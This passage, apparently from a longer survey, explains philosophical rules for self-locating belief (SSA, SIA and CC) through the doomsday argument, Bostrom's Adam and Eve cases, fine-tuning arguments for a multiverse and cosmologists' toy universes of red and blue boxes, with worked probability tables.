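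Richard Gott's version uses time in place of birth rank. If you observe something at a random point in its life, there is a 95% chance that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a human species 200,000 years old, that means between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Olum answers with an example about radioactive nuclei. In a simplified version, a laboratory steadily produces equal numbers of nuclei that last one day and nuclei that last a hundred days. You pick one and find it is less than a day old. This is a hundred times more likely if the nucleus is short-lived, but at any moment the laboratory contains a hundred times as many long-lived nuclei. The two factors cancel, so the odds are even. Nobody disputes the second factor here, because all the nuclei exist. The dispute about SIA is over whether the same factor applies to people who exist only if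 a theory is true.

Olum adds that SSA makes humanity's prospects depend on events that can't affect us. Suppose God repeats the toss many times, creating ten people on each heads and a thousand on each tails. Even under SSA, you would then expect to be in a large group until you looked at your room number, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms would bring the odds of heads to about 1:1. With only one toss, the same discovery gives heads a probability of 100/101. So the probability that your own coin landed heads depends on whether God tossed others in places you will never reach. Olum also cites Bostrom's own view that a large number of alien civilisations, some short-lived and some long-lived, would cancel the doomsday argument.

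### Coins that nobody has tossed yet

The doomsday argument surprises people, but many find it hard to say which probability it gets wrong. Bostrom's Adam and Eve cases make this easier to see. Adam and Eve are the only people, and they know that if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy, because if they were going to have billions of descendants, it would be an incredible coincidence for them to be the first two people. Under SSA the serpent is right, and the risk of pregnancy is less than one in a billion.

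In another case, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, which normally has a probability of one in ten thousand. If a child would lead to two billion people in all, the odds that a deer will appear become about 100,000 to 1 in favour, so Adam can apparently make a deer appear by making a plan.

Adelstein's version uses coins. God tells Adam, who knows that he is the first human, that twenty fair coins will be tossed. Unless all of them land heads, God will make Adam a wife, and ten billion people will result. The chance of twenty heads is 1 in 1,048,576. SSA multiplies the odds of twenty heads by ten billion, so Adam should be confident of that outcome at about 9,500:1. Under SIA, there is only one person Adam could be however the coins land, so his probability for twenty heads stays at 1 in 1,048,576.

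Bostrom notes that Leslie is willing to accept consequences like these. According to Olum, Leslie also limits them by holding that the doomsday argument depends on the absence of radical indeterminism. Olum explains why indeterminism might matter. To imitate SSA in a laboratory, an experimenter would have to give you an equal chance of each of a thousand rooms if the coin will land tails, and a place in the first ten if it will land heads. But she has to fill the first ten rooms before the toss, so she can do this only if she knows in advance how the coin will land. In that case, your room number is evidence of what she knows. If nothing yet determines the toss, she can't have this knowledge, and the experiment is impossible.

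Leslie also counterattacks with an example from the astronomer Marochnik, who proposed that planets form only around stars at a special distance from the centre of the galaxy. Suppose he had proposed this before anybody knew where the Sun was, and astronomers then found it at that distance. This would seem to support his theory strongly, but under SIA the theory ends up no more probable than one on which planets are everywhere. If the special region contains 1% of the stars, the odds under SIA start at 100:1 against Marochnik's theory, and the discovery only brings them to 1:1. Olum accepts this result but admits that it is counterintuitive. He stresses that the discovery does raise the theory's probability a great deal, and that under SIA it was very low beforehand.

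In 2001, Bostrom responded by separating belief from causation. Under SSA, Adam has reason to expect the deer, but Bostrom argues that we need not conclude that Adam has any power over deer, or that strange coincidences would have occurred if he had tried. Adam can believe that the deer will come if he makes the plan. He can also believe that, if he doesn't make it, it would be false that the deer would have come had he made it. Bostrom adds that probabilistic reasoning sometimes misleads people in unusual circumstances, and being one of the first two humans is very unusual.

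This removes the magic, but the problem remains. As Adelstein says, the complaint was never that Adam might turn out to be wrong. A theory on which people who feel lucky should be 90% confident of heads would be bad even if it gave them no power over coins. Adam's confidence that the deer will appear is unreasonable for the same reason, whatever he believes would cause it to appear.

In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković (2001) defends SSA on two other grounds. The first is that backward causation leads to paradox only if somebody can use it to prevent its own cause, like a time traveller who kills his grandfather, and nothing in these cases allows that. The second is that objective chances differ from the degrees of belief that follow from our ignorance. The chance of an asteroid impact can't depend on what the impact would lead to, but our probability for it might. This is reasonable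 for asteroids, whose paths we don't fully know, but it helps less with a fair coin, because Adam knows the chance.

In later work, Ćirković suggested that such set-ups are very unlikely to arise, so Adam should expect something to stop him from carrying out his plan. Adelstein replies with a case in which nothing else is likely to intervene. A device will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47, and the world faces few other threats. If survival would make the total population a thousand times larger, SSA raises the probability of 47 from 2% to about 95%.

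SIA has the reverse problem. Suppose that a poker game a century ago would have led to a vastly larger population if the players had been dealt a series of royal flushes. Under SIA, you should believe that they were. Adelstein defends this by comparing it with ordinary inferences about the past. We believe that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because it explains evidence we have now, and in his view the royal flushes would explain your existence. The outcome of a future game can't explain evidence you already have. Under SIA, your credence in the outcome of a future toss therefore matches its chance, provided you know you are living before the toss. If you can't tell whether you are the original or one of many later copies, SIA again favours the outcome that produces the copies.

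### Bostrom changes the reference class

Bostrom rejects SIA, and he writes on his *Anthropic Preprint Archive* that he thinks the doomsday argument is not valid. He therefore wants the probability of heads in the jackets case to be 1/2 both in the dark and after you see a red jacket. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he does this by applying SSA to observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's life, and letting the reference class change from one moment to another.

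His example returns to the machine that makes a black-bearded man however the coin lands and adds a white-bearded man on heads. Each man now spends an hour in the dark and an hour with the light on. If the reference class contains every observer-moment, the moments when someone knows he has a black beard make up 1/4 of the class on heads and 1/2 on tails. Discovering that your beard is black therefore lowers the probability of heads to 1/3. If people who know they have black beards instead form a class of their own, the proportion is 1 on both heads and tails. The probability of heads then stays at 1/2, as it was in the dark, when the class consisted of people who didn't know the colour of their beards.

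Conditionalising seems to forbid changing your reference class after you look. Bostrom answers, as he does for Sleeping Beauty, that you lose information as well as gain it, since "this is a moment in the dark" is no longer true. He concludes only that you may change your class. The doomsday argument is then inconclusive, because it relies on a class you don't have to use.

Adelstein objects to a view with the same structure, on which small and large populations are equally probable both before and after you learn that your birth rank is early. Before you learn your rank, you know that a late one would prove that the population is large. If an early rank isn't evidence for a small population, then learning your rank can only make you more confident that the population is large. He calls this "the probabilistic version of heads I win, tails we're even". This objection also relies on the averaging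 condition, so his claim that only SIA avoids the doomsday argument is limited to rules that conditionalise and divide a world's probability equally among its centres. CC also avoids the doomsday argument, since somebody has your birth rank on either theory, but it does so by giving up conditionalisation.

SSA would become CC if the reference class were as narrow as possible, containing only people with exactly your evidence. Every centre in the class would then be live, so the proportion would be 1 in any world with a live centre and 0 in any other, which is CC's factor. Bostrom rejects this class because it would make science impossible in a large universe. With this class, SSA would also make CC's mistake in the case of the three people and the coloured lights, giving odds of 1:1 instead of 2:1.

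Carlsmith describes a similar case where God creates ten people whichever way the coin lands. On heads, one wears red and nine wear blue, and on tails, all ten wear red. You see that you are wearing red. SIA and SSA with a broad reference class both reduce the probability of heads to 1/11, but if the class contains only people who know they are wearing red, it stays at 1/2. Bostrom's approach therefore needs the narrow class when tails adds a million people in blue, and a broad one when the population is fixed. Someone in a red jacket knows the same kind of thing about herself in both cases, so the only reason for her to use different classes seems to be that each gives the answer Bostrom wants.

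### Nine bystanders who always see green

A small change to the even split shows how much the result depends on the reference class. Both theories stay the same, except that the coin theory now includes nine bystanders who are certain to see green. You see red, so you know you are not a bystander.

SSA's factor for the many-observer theory is 5/10, or 1/2. If the bystanders are outside the reference class, the coin theory's factor is also 1/2 and the theories remain equally probable. If they are inside it, only one of the ten observers might see red, so the coin theory's factor is 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20. The odds become 10:1 in favor of the many-observer theory, and its probability rises to 10/11.

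SIA gives 10/11 either way, because the expected number of live centres is 5 on one theory and 1/2 on the other. CC gives 2/3 either way, because somebody is certain to see red on one theory and has an even chance of doing so on the other. If you count only some of the bystanders, each one adds 1 to SSA's odds:

| Bystanders in the reference class | SSA's odds for the many-observer theory | SSA | SIA | CC |
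|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 1/2 | 10/11 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2:1 | 2/3 | 10/11 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5:1 | 5/6 | 10/11 | 2/3 |
| 9 | 10:1 | 10/11 | 10/11 | 2/3 |

SSA matches SIA in the last row because counting all nine bystanders gives the two theories equal populations.

In Carlsmith's example, heads produces one person in a white room and nine chimpanzees in the jungle, and tails produces ten people in white rooms. You are a person in a white room. SSA gives heads a probability of 1/11 if chimpanzees belong to the reference class and 1/2 if they don't. In Olum's example, counting the chimpanzees makes heads more likely instead. Heads produces ten humans, and tails produces ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. SSA gives heads a probability of 100/101 if the chimpanzees count and 1/2 if they don't. As Olum says, you end up needing to know about the intellectual abilities of chimpanzees even though you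 already know that you aren't one.

Bostrom's theory works with any reference class above the minimum, and he thinks it would be wrong to rule out the alternatives without good reason. Rational people with the same evidence and the same priors can therefore disagree about the coin. This is tolerable if choosing a reference class is like choosing a prior, since rational people can disagree about priors too. But a prior expresses how plausible you find a theory, and it is unclear what opinion about the world you express by excluding chimpanzees from the reference class.

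Adelstein argues that using this freedom to block the doomsday argument would require excluding future people from the reference class simply because they are in the future. Excluding them for being very different from us isn't enough, since the argument would then predict that few people like us are still to come. He tests this with an Adam who doesn't know who he is or what year it is. This Adam should think that, if there will be ten billion people, he is unlikely to be the first. A voice then tells him that he is the first. Unless he accepted SIA, he now has strong evidence that there won't be many people, and he didn't have to classify anyone as future to get it.

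Excluding future people from the reference class would also leave past people in it. Adelstein imagines archaeologists who find strong evidence that a quadrillion prehistoric people once lived, all very similar to us. If the reference class otherwise contains about a hundred billion people, SSA divides the odds that these prehistoric people existed by about ten thousand, because if they had, you would almost certainly have been prehistoric. A presumptuous philosopher who follows SSA would tell the archaeologists that their data must be wrong.

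### An argument from objective chance

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, starts instead from David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that if you know the objective chance of an event and have no further information about its outcome, your degree of belief should equal that chance. It is hard to say when this principle applies to someone who doesn't know who or where she is. Thomas answers that the chances should guide you when your evidence picks out exactly one centre in each world that remains possible.

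That condition holds in the jackets case once you see red, because each world has one person in red. Your probability for heads should therefore be 1/2, as under SIA. Under SSA, the odds would be a million to one in favour of heads. In the dark the condition fails, but Thomas's method still gives an answer. Suppose the people in the tails world are numbered from 1 to 1,000,001, and someone tells you that you are either the person in the heads world or number 1 in the tails world. Your evidence then leaves one possible centre in each world, so the two should be equally probable. The same holds for every other number. If you would respond to each of these announcements by conditionalising, each of the 1,000,001 tails centres must already be as probable for you as the single heads centre. The odds in the dark are therefore 1,000,001:1 for tails, as under SIA.

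Nowhere does this argument assume that your existence is evidence, or that people who feel the same from the inside are equally likely to be you. The equal division follows from the chances. Thomas proves a general rule, which he calls Proportionality:

probability that I am F, given that I am G = expected number of Gs that are F ÷ expected number of Gs

Let G be "a person in this experiment" and F be "a person in the heads world". Given the chances, the expected number of Fs is 1/2 and the expected number of Gs is 500,001, so heads has probability (1/2)/500,001 = 1/1,000,002, or odds of 1:1,000,001.

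Thomas treats the doomsday argument the same way. He supposes that humanity is equally likely to die out after 100 billion people or after 100 quadrillion, and that you learn you are the 70 billionth. Each world has exactly one person with that rank, so your probability for early extinction should be 1/2. Before you knew your rank, you must then have favoured the larger population by a million to one. Thomas doesn't find this troubling, because someone with no idea of her place in history is in a very strange position, and we have few reliable intuitions about what she should believe.

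Thomas's argument supports SIA's numbers but not the usual reason for them. He doubts that existing can count as evidence, since each of us may be able to know that we exist without any evidence. If so, our existence could not favour one theory over another, even if some cosmic lottery had selected the population. Lewis himself would have rejected the argument, because he held that learning "it is Monday" gives Sleeping Beauty a kind of evidence that overrides the chances. Thomas replies that it is hard to find an independent reason for this, since her situation on Monday is so similar to her situation on Sunday, when everyone agrees that the chances apply. A double-halfer can keep the chances on both days, but only by giving up conditionalising.

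The argument applies directly only where the theories have known chances. It covers coin tosses, and perhaps some of the dangers facing humanity, but we know of no chance process that decided between T1 and T2. Thomas suggests that our ordinary judgements of plausibility may work like chances, because we normally make them while taking our own place in the world for granted. If the physicists' even odds are a judgement of that kind, the presumptuous philosopher's trillion-to-one odds follow after all, as long as he might be one of T2's extra observers.

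Thomas acknowledges that duplicates raise a further difficulty. Suppose that the 100 quadrillion people are a million distant copies of the same 100 billion. If you know that you are the 70 billionth person in your own region, you could still be any of a million people. By his rule, you should then be extremely confident of the larger population, however well you know your surroundings. He accepts this conclusion. Accepting it still leaves the probability of heads in an everyday coin toss at 1/2, provided that the expected number of your duplicates doesn't depend on how the coin lands.

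## What changes if a theory might have produced no observers?

In the colour cases so far, a green toss produced somebody who saw green. Suppose instead that anyone who would have seen green does not exist. Under the coin theory, the toss produces either one observer, who sees red, or no one. Under the many-observer theory, five observers exist and all see red, while the five who saw green in the even split do not exist. The theories are equally probable beforehand, and you see red.

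The many-observer theory has the same posteriors under SIA and CC as in the even split, 10/11 and 2/3 respectively. Its posterior under SSA rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because the live proportion under that theory goes from 5/10 to 5/5, which doubles the factor.

Only SSA's answer depends on whether the green-seers exist, because they are dead centres, and dead centres don't affect the other two rules. Even under SSA, the coin theory's green-seer makes no difference, because if she exists she is the whole population and the live proportion is 0, and if she doesn't, the empty world also counts as 0. The change comes entirely from the many-observer theory, where people who saw green shared a world with people who saw red.

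The same substitution works in the other variants:

| What the ten observers see | SSA, green-seers exist | SSA, green means nobody | CC | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten red | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 20/21 |
| Five red, five green | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 10/11 |
| One red, nine green | 1/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Each tosses a separate coin | 1/2 | about 0.666 | about 0.666 | 10/11 |
| One coin for all ten | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10/11 |

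If the green-seers are removed, SSA agrees with CC in every row. Everyone who exists then sees red, so the live proportion is 1 in any inhabited world and 0 in an empty one. CC uses the same factors.

CC also no longer shifts towards the many-observer theory when you look. It already assigns that theory a probability of 2/3 before you open your eyes, because the coin theory might have produced no one. The probability stays at 2/3 when you look because red is the only colour you could see.

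### Existence first, then proportion

SSA's factor for a theory is the product of two terms:

chance that anyone exists × expected proportion of live centres, given that someone exists

Let e be the chance that the theory produces an inhabited world, and let r be the average live proportion across its inhabited worlds. Empty worlds count as zero, so the average over all the theory's worlds is e × r + (1 − e) × 0 = e × r.

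The coin theory has a factor of 1/2 whether green produces an observer who sees green or no observer at all. In the first case, an observer was certain to exist and had a 1/2 chance of seeing red, so the factor is 1 × 1/2. In the second, there was a 1/2 chance that an observer would exist, and that observer was certain to see red, so the factor is 1/2 × 1.

The first term is the confirmation factor of the most minimal observer-existence rule, which ignores what anybody sees. For someone who follows SSA, this rule gives the right first step, and it gives the whole answer if every possible observer would have the same evidence.

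SIA's factor also splits into the chance that anyone exists and the expected number of live centres if someone does, but a large number can outweigh a small chance. Suppose one theory is certain to produce a single observer, who sees red. A rival would probably produce nobody, but has a 1/100 chance of producing a thousand observers, who all see red. SSA and CC give the rival a factor of 1/100, so both favour the first theory by 100:1. SIA gives it a factor of 1/100 × 1,000 = 10, so SIA favours the rival by 10:1.

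### Fine-tuned constants and free ones

Cosmology contains a real version of this test. Physical theories include constants, such as the strength of gravity, whose values they do not explain. In the standard example, given by Bradley (2012) in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*, slightly stronger gravity would have made the universe collapse moments after the big bang, and slightly weaker gravity would have let matter fly apart too fast to form molecules. Physicists call a universe fine-tuned for life if its constants had to fall within a very narrow range for anyone to exist in it. If the constants were set at random, a single universe would almost certainly have contained no life. A multiverse, a large collection of universes with different constants, would be much more likely to contain life somewhere.

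In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom compares a fine-tuned constant with a free one, meaning that observers could exist whatever its value. Suppose the constant could have had any of a million equally likely values. In either case, a single universe has a one-in-a-million chance of having the value we measure. If the constant is fine-tuned so that observers can exist only at that value, a large enough multiverse almost certainly contains observers, and all of them measure what we measure. SSA then multiplies the odds of the multiverse over a single universe by nearly a million. If the constant is free, universes with other values also contain observers, who correspond to the green-seers. Only about one in a million of the multiverse's observers then measures what we do, so SSA leaves the odds unchanged.

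As Bostrom notes, this requires the observers in the other universes to belong to your reference class. He also concludes that extra observers add no support for a theory once it makes it practically certain that someone has your evidence. For example, a multiverse ten times larger gets no further support if the proportion of observers who have your evidence is the same.

A universe without ordinary observers would, if large enough, still contain what Bostrom calls freak observers, such as brains that form by chance in the radiation from black holes. He argues that they hardly affect the comparison, because their experiences would be random and only a minute fraction of them would have evidence like ours. Adding them to the coin theory's empty world is like putting green-seers back into it, which makes no difference under SSA.

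### One universe or four

Isaacs and colleagues add empty universes to their toy example of one universe or four. Each universe is a room in one of four equally likely colours, and yours is black. The prior probability is 2/3 for one universe and 1/3 for four. In the first version, every room contains one person. In the second, each room has a 1/10 chance of containing one person and is otherwise empty, independently of its colour and of the other rooms.

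| Rule | Factor for four universes, all inhabited | Posterior | Factor if each is inhabited with chance 1/10 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | about 2.7 | 0.58 | about 3.8 | 0.66 |
| SIA | 4 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.67 |
| SSA | 1 | 0.33 | about 3.4 | 0.63 |

The factors here are ratios, the four-universe theory's factor divided by the one-universe theory's. In general, let p be the chance that a universe is inhabited, q the chance that an inhabitant has your evidence, and n the number of universes in the multiverse. The ratios are then:

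- CC: (1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ) ÷ pq
- SIA: n
- SSA: (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) ÷ p

SSA multiplies the chance that someone exists by the expected proportion of people in black rooms, given that someone exists. A single universe is inhabited with chance p, and its inhabitant is in a black room with chance q, so the product is p × q. With n universes, all of them are empty with chance (1 − p)ⁿ, so someone exists with chance 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Each person still has chance q of being in a black room, so the expected proportion is still q. It cancels when we divide the second product by the first, leaving [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / p. In the second version, someone exists with chance 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439 if there are four universes and 0.1 if there is one, so the ratio is 3.439.

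CC's formula has the same form, with pq in place of p, because CC depends only on whether some universe contains a person in a black room. Under CC, an empty room counts the same as a room with a person who sees white. Under SIA, the expected number of people in black rooms is npq if there are n universes and pq if there is one, so the ratio is n no matter how rare life is.

The rarer life is, the closer the three rules come to one another. These are the ratios for a thousand universes and the same four colours:

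| Chance that a universe is inhabited | CC | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 40 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 885 | 1,000 | 632 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 999.9 | 1,000 | 999.5 |

In the last row, even a thousand universes together would almost never contain more than one person. In a world with at most one person, the number of live centres, their proportion and whether there is one at all (1 or 0) are equal, so the rules give the same result. If the multiverse is large enough to make life practically certain, the results differ again. SSA's ratio then levels off at 1/p and CC's at 1/pq, while SIA's keeps growing with n.

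### Is the evidence only about this universe?

The philosophers Ian Hacking and Roger White have argued that fine-tuning doesn't support a multiverse. Hacking imagines a gambler who is asked whether the dice have been rolled many times tonight. He waits for the next roll, sees a double six and concludes that there have probably been many rolls. Hacking called this mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy. The chance of a double six on this roll is 1/36 however many rolls came before it. In the same way, they say, the chance that this universe would permit life does not depend on how many others there are.

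Other universes make it more likely that some universe has life, but White replies that we know something more specific, that our own universe does. Specific evidence can cancel the effect of a vaguer fact that it implies. For example, knowing only that somebody feels sick today supports the suggestion that Adam got drunk last night a little, but knowing that you yourself feel sick doesn't.

Isaacs and colleagues accept that we must use the specific evidence, but they deny that its probability is obviously the same with one universe as with many. You pick out "this universe" by living in it. As with the names Alpha and Beta, the chance that a particular universe has life does not settle the probability that the universe you named this way has life.

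Stamping a number on each universe, and letting the inhabitants read it, makes the disagreement easier to calculate. Keep the 1/10 chance of life, ignore the colours, and compare four universes, numbered 1 to 4, with one. The table gives the factors in favour of four:

| What you learn | CC | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| You exist, and you can't read the number | 3.44 | 4 | 3.44 |
| You are in universe 1, and a lone universe would also have been number 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
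| You are in universe 1, and a lone universe would have had a random number from 1 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.44 |

In the middle row, CC and SIA give the same answer as Hacking and White. Universe 1 exists on both theories and has the same 1/10 chance of life on each, so finding life there is no evidence about the others. SSA slightly favours the single universe, because other inhabited universes would reduce your chance of being in universe 1. In the bottom row, universe 1 is more likely to exist if there are four universes, so finding life there supports the multiverse again. The objection therefore depends on assuming that our universe would have existed on either theory.

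Boyce defends that assumption in *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*. Critics of the objection have argued that our universe is more likely to exist if there are many universes, perhaps because a universe could not have had different constants and still been the same one. Boyce, following Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust, replies that this is an argument from our universe's existence, not from its fine-tuning. To assess fine-tuning, we should take this universe's existence as known and ask whether other universes make it more likely that this one permits life. If its constants could not have been different, it was certain to permit life given that it exists, so its fine-tuning supports no theory, including the theory that somebody designed it.

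Boyce fairly separates the two arguments, but this does not settle what we should believe about the multiverse, because our evidence includes both facts. He also grants that his probabilities, which treat all necessary truths as known, may not match the degrees of belief that people like us should have. If the universes are numbered, we cannot tell which number is ours.

Bradley replies to Hacking and White that the gambler would have seen the roll however the dice landed, but nobody could have observed a lifeless universe. Bradley compares this to drawing from an urn that holds either one ball, whose size was decided by a coin toss, or two balls, one large and one small. If the hole in the urn lets both sizes through, a small ball comes out half the time in either case, so drawing one is no evidence of how many balls there are. If only small balls fit, one comes out half the time when the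 urn holds one ball and every time when it holds two, so drawing a small ball favours two balls by 2:1.

Let b be the chance that each universe has the right constants. The chance that at least one of two universes has them is 1 − (1 − b)², which equals b(2 − b) and is greater than b. The ratio of the two-universe theory's chance to the one-universe theory's is therefore 2 − b. Bradley then drops the assumption that somebody is sure to observe a suitable universe. He supposes instead that we observe one with chance s, whether there are one or two. This multiplies both theories' chances by s, so the ratio is still 2 − b, the same as SSA's formula gives for two universes.

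The calculation assumes that we might have found ourselves in whichever universe had the right constants. White denies this, and says that accepting it would mean thinking of ourselves as disembodied spirits waiting for a suitable big bang. In *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* (2009), Bradley had already answered that the argument works even if we could have existed only in this universe, since more universes make it more likely that this one exists. Boyce sets this reply aside as a different argument.

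White later restated his objection without naming the universe, and asked why other universes should make it more likely that *I* would observe anything. He considered the answer that more universes give each possible person more chances to be born, which is in effect SIA. He rejected it partly because it would apply even if every universe were sure to contain life. He added that fine-tuning would then weaken the case for a multiverse, because extra universes would add fewer people. Isaacs and colleagues point out that this last claim is wrong, because fine-tuning reduces the expected number of people on both theories by the same factor, so SIA's ratio remains n. They agree with White that SIA's argument for a multiverse doesn't depend on fine-tuning. CC and SSA can connect other universes to your chance of observing something without a pool of possible people. They need only assume that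 you are less likely to observe something if there may be no observers.

Goff (2024) sides with Hacking and White in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?* and argues that the multiverse of inflation and string theory supports the view that our universe could have had different constants. *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse* rejects Hacking and White's objection but gives other reasons to resist the argument for a multiverse.

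### Two theorems about any rule

SIA gives a multiverse no extra support for fine-tuning, and SSA gives it no support without fine-tuning. A rule that combined both features would never support a multiverse, so Isaacs and colleagues looked for general limits on what a rule can do. They prove two theorems from these conditions:

- *Separable priors.* Every universe has the same probabilities for what it contains, independently of the other universes and of how many there are.
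- *Local evidence.* If two universes are exact duplicates on the inside, their inhabitants have the same evidence.
- *Evidential posteriors.* If the inhabited universes of two worlds match one for one in their inhabitants' evidence, the rule multiplies both worlds' priors by the same factor.
- *Agents.* The rule gives probability zero to there being no observers.

The conditions do not require a rule to conditionalise or to treat all the live centres in a world as equally likely, so the theorems also cover rules that give unequal weights to the branches of a quantum world.

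The first theorem is that every rule that meets the conditions raises the odds of n universes against one when n is more than 1 but less than 1/p, where p is the chance that a lone universe is inhabited. The proof for two universes starts from the chance that exactly one is inhabited, 2p(1 − p), which is greater than p when p is less than 1/2. An empty universe gives nobody any evidence, so the rule cannot shift the odds between a lone inhabited universe and an inhabited universe with an empty neighbour. If there is only one universe, it must be inhabited, since you exist. The odds of two universes therefore rise by a factor of at least 2(1 − p), and the possibility that both are inhabited can only increase that factor.

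The same reasoning gives a minimum of n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ for n universes. In the toy multiverse with a 1/10 chance of life, the minimum is 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.9, and all three rules exceed it. With a hundred universes, it is very unlikely that exactly one is inhabited, so the minimum is only about 0.003 and the argument no longer guarantees any support.

The second theorem covers a multiverse of any size, but it needs one more condition. Isaacs and colleagues call this condition ordinariness: if every universe were inhabited, your evidence should not favour one universe over many. They prove the theorem by considering each possible number k of inhabited universes. Your evidence supports a world with n universes, k of them inhabited, as strongly as a world with just those k, because the empty ones are irrelevant. By ordinariness, it supports k inhabited universes at least as strongly as one. Given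 that life exists, then, your evidence does not count against the multiverse, whatever the value of k. The multiverse also had a better chance of containing life, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ rather than p, so its odds must rise by at least the ratio of those two chances, which is SSA's formula from the toy multiverse. Under any rule that meets all the conditions, your evidence must therefore support a multiverse at least as strongly as the bare fact that life exists does.

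### What a rule must give up

Escaping the theorems means giving up one of their conditions, and some are easier to give up than others. Isaacs and colleagues regard separable priors as an idealisation. For example, you might think that God wanted at least one universe to have life and did not care how many universes there were. A lone universe would then be certain to contain life, so finding life would be no evidence for more universes. Such dependence can also favour a multiverse. Boyce mentions the physicist Lee Smolin's theory that universes form from black holes and inherit similar constants. Some of the constants that permit life also produce many black holes, so on this theory a life-permitting universe is likely to be one of many related universes.

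Giving up local evidence would mean that what happens in other universes affects your evidence, for instance because you somehow know directly whether they exist. Isaacs and colleagues think it would be surprising if the right theory depended on this.

SSA itself can violate ordinariness. Suppose each inhabited universe is equally likely to have one inhabitant or ninety-nine, and you find that you are alone in yours. If there is just one universe and it is inhabited, the expected live proportion is 1/2. If there are a great many, it is about 1/100, because about one observer in a hundred is alone. SSA therefore favours the single universe by about 50:1 if every universe is inhabited. Now suppose each universe has only a one-in-a-million chance of life. A vast multiverse makes life practically certain, which multiplies the odds in its favour by a million, while its crowded universes divide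 them by 50. SSA then favours the multiverse by 20,000:1. SSA would fail to support a large multiverse only if the evidence against it were as strong as the fine-tuning.

Hacking and White's answer, that the odds never change, means a ratio of 1. This is below the minimum of 2.9 in the toy multiverse, so any rule that gives their answer must break a condition. One such rule is a version of SSA that counts empty universes in the reference class as though they were dead centres. The expected live proportion is then pq whether there is one universe or four, so the ratio is 1. This rule breaks the condition on evidential posteriors, because adding an empty universe to a world reduces that world's factor even though nobody's evidence changes. In the case where green means nobody, the rule also puts the many-observer theory back at 1/2 by counting the five missing people as if they were there and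 saw green, which would be like counting the rock as a man with a white beard in Bostrom's case of the bearded men.

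## What do physicists conclude from universes of red and blue boxes?

Cosmologists have argued over the same rules using a toy universe of coloured boxes. *Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki, 2007) describes a universe that passes through a series of cycles, which later papers redraw as boxes. Each box is red or blue, and the colours could stand for two possible temperatures of the radiation left over from the big bang. Whatever its colour, each box has a chance p of containing an observer, and observers see colours accurately. All the boxes are red on one theory, but only some are on the other. The two theories start out equally probable, and you then see red.

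Hartle and Srednicki take the evidence to be that at least one red box contains an observer. If a theory has r red boxes, they are all empty with probability (1 − p)ʳ, so the likelihood of the evidence is 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. CC would use the same likelihood.

Suppose there are ten boxes, each inhabited with probability 1/2, and the "some red" theory has just one red box. The probability that at least one observer sees red is 1023/1024 under "all red" and 1/2 under "some red", so the odds are about 2:1 for "all red". If you assume that you are a typical observer, your probability of seeing red is 1 under "all red" and 1/10 under "some red", so the odds are 10:1. SIA and SSA both give 10:1, because the two theories have the same expected population.

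Now add boxes, keeping one in ten red under "some red":

| Boxes | Red boxes under "some red" | Hartle and Srednicki's odds, p = 1/2 | Their odds, p = 1/1,000 | Odds if you are typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.00:1 | 9.96:1 | 10:1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.33:1 | 9.91:1 | 10:1 |
| 50 | 5 | 1.03:1 | 9.78:1 | 10:1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.00:1 | 9.56:1 | 10:1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.00:1 | 6.64:1 | 10:1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.00:1 | 1.58:1 | 10:1 |

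The two methods agree when observers are so rare that you are almost certainly the only one. When both theories have many inhabited red boxes, Hartle and Srednicki's odds fall to 1:1, even though nine in ten observers see blue under "some red". They accept this result. It could apply to our own universe, because theories of cosmic inflation tend to imply that every conceivable situation occurs a huge number of times.

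Their evidence goes far beyond a colour and includes every record of every experiment and "every available description of every leaf". Their rule is therefore close to Neal's FNC, but it uses the evidence of the whole scientific community instead of one person's. As with FNC, the extra detail only delays the fall to 1:1.

### Humans and jovians

Hartle and Srednicki defend their rule with a parable. On one theory, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and far outnumber humans. On the other, Jupiter is empty. Suppose the first theory implies 99 jovians for every human. If you treat yourself as a random draw from the solar system's intelligent beings, being human multiplies the odds of an empty Jupiter by 100, even though nobody has looked for life there. They find this absurd. They also mention the astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who in 1698 took Earth to be a typical planet and inferred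 that the others had inhabitants and some liquid like water.

Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, replies that we already know from our data that we are not jovians. He keeps the assumption that we are typical, but only among observers who have our data. Under that assumption, our existence is no evidence about whether there is life on Jupiter.

Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, keep the wide class and add SIA. Someone who knows only that he is an intelligent being in the solar system should then favour the jovian theory by 100:1, because it gives him 100 times as many chances to exist. When he learns that he is on Earth, the odds return to 1:1. Garriga and Vilenkin adopt SIA only for the sake of argument and describe it as controversial.

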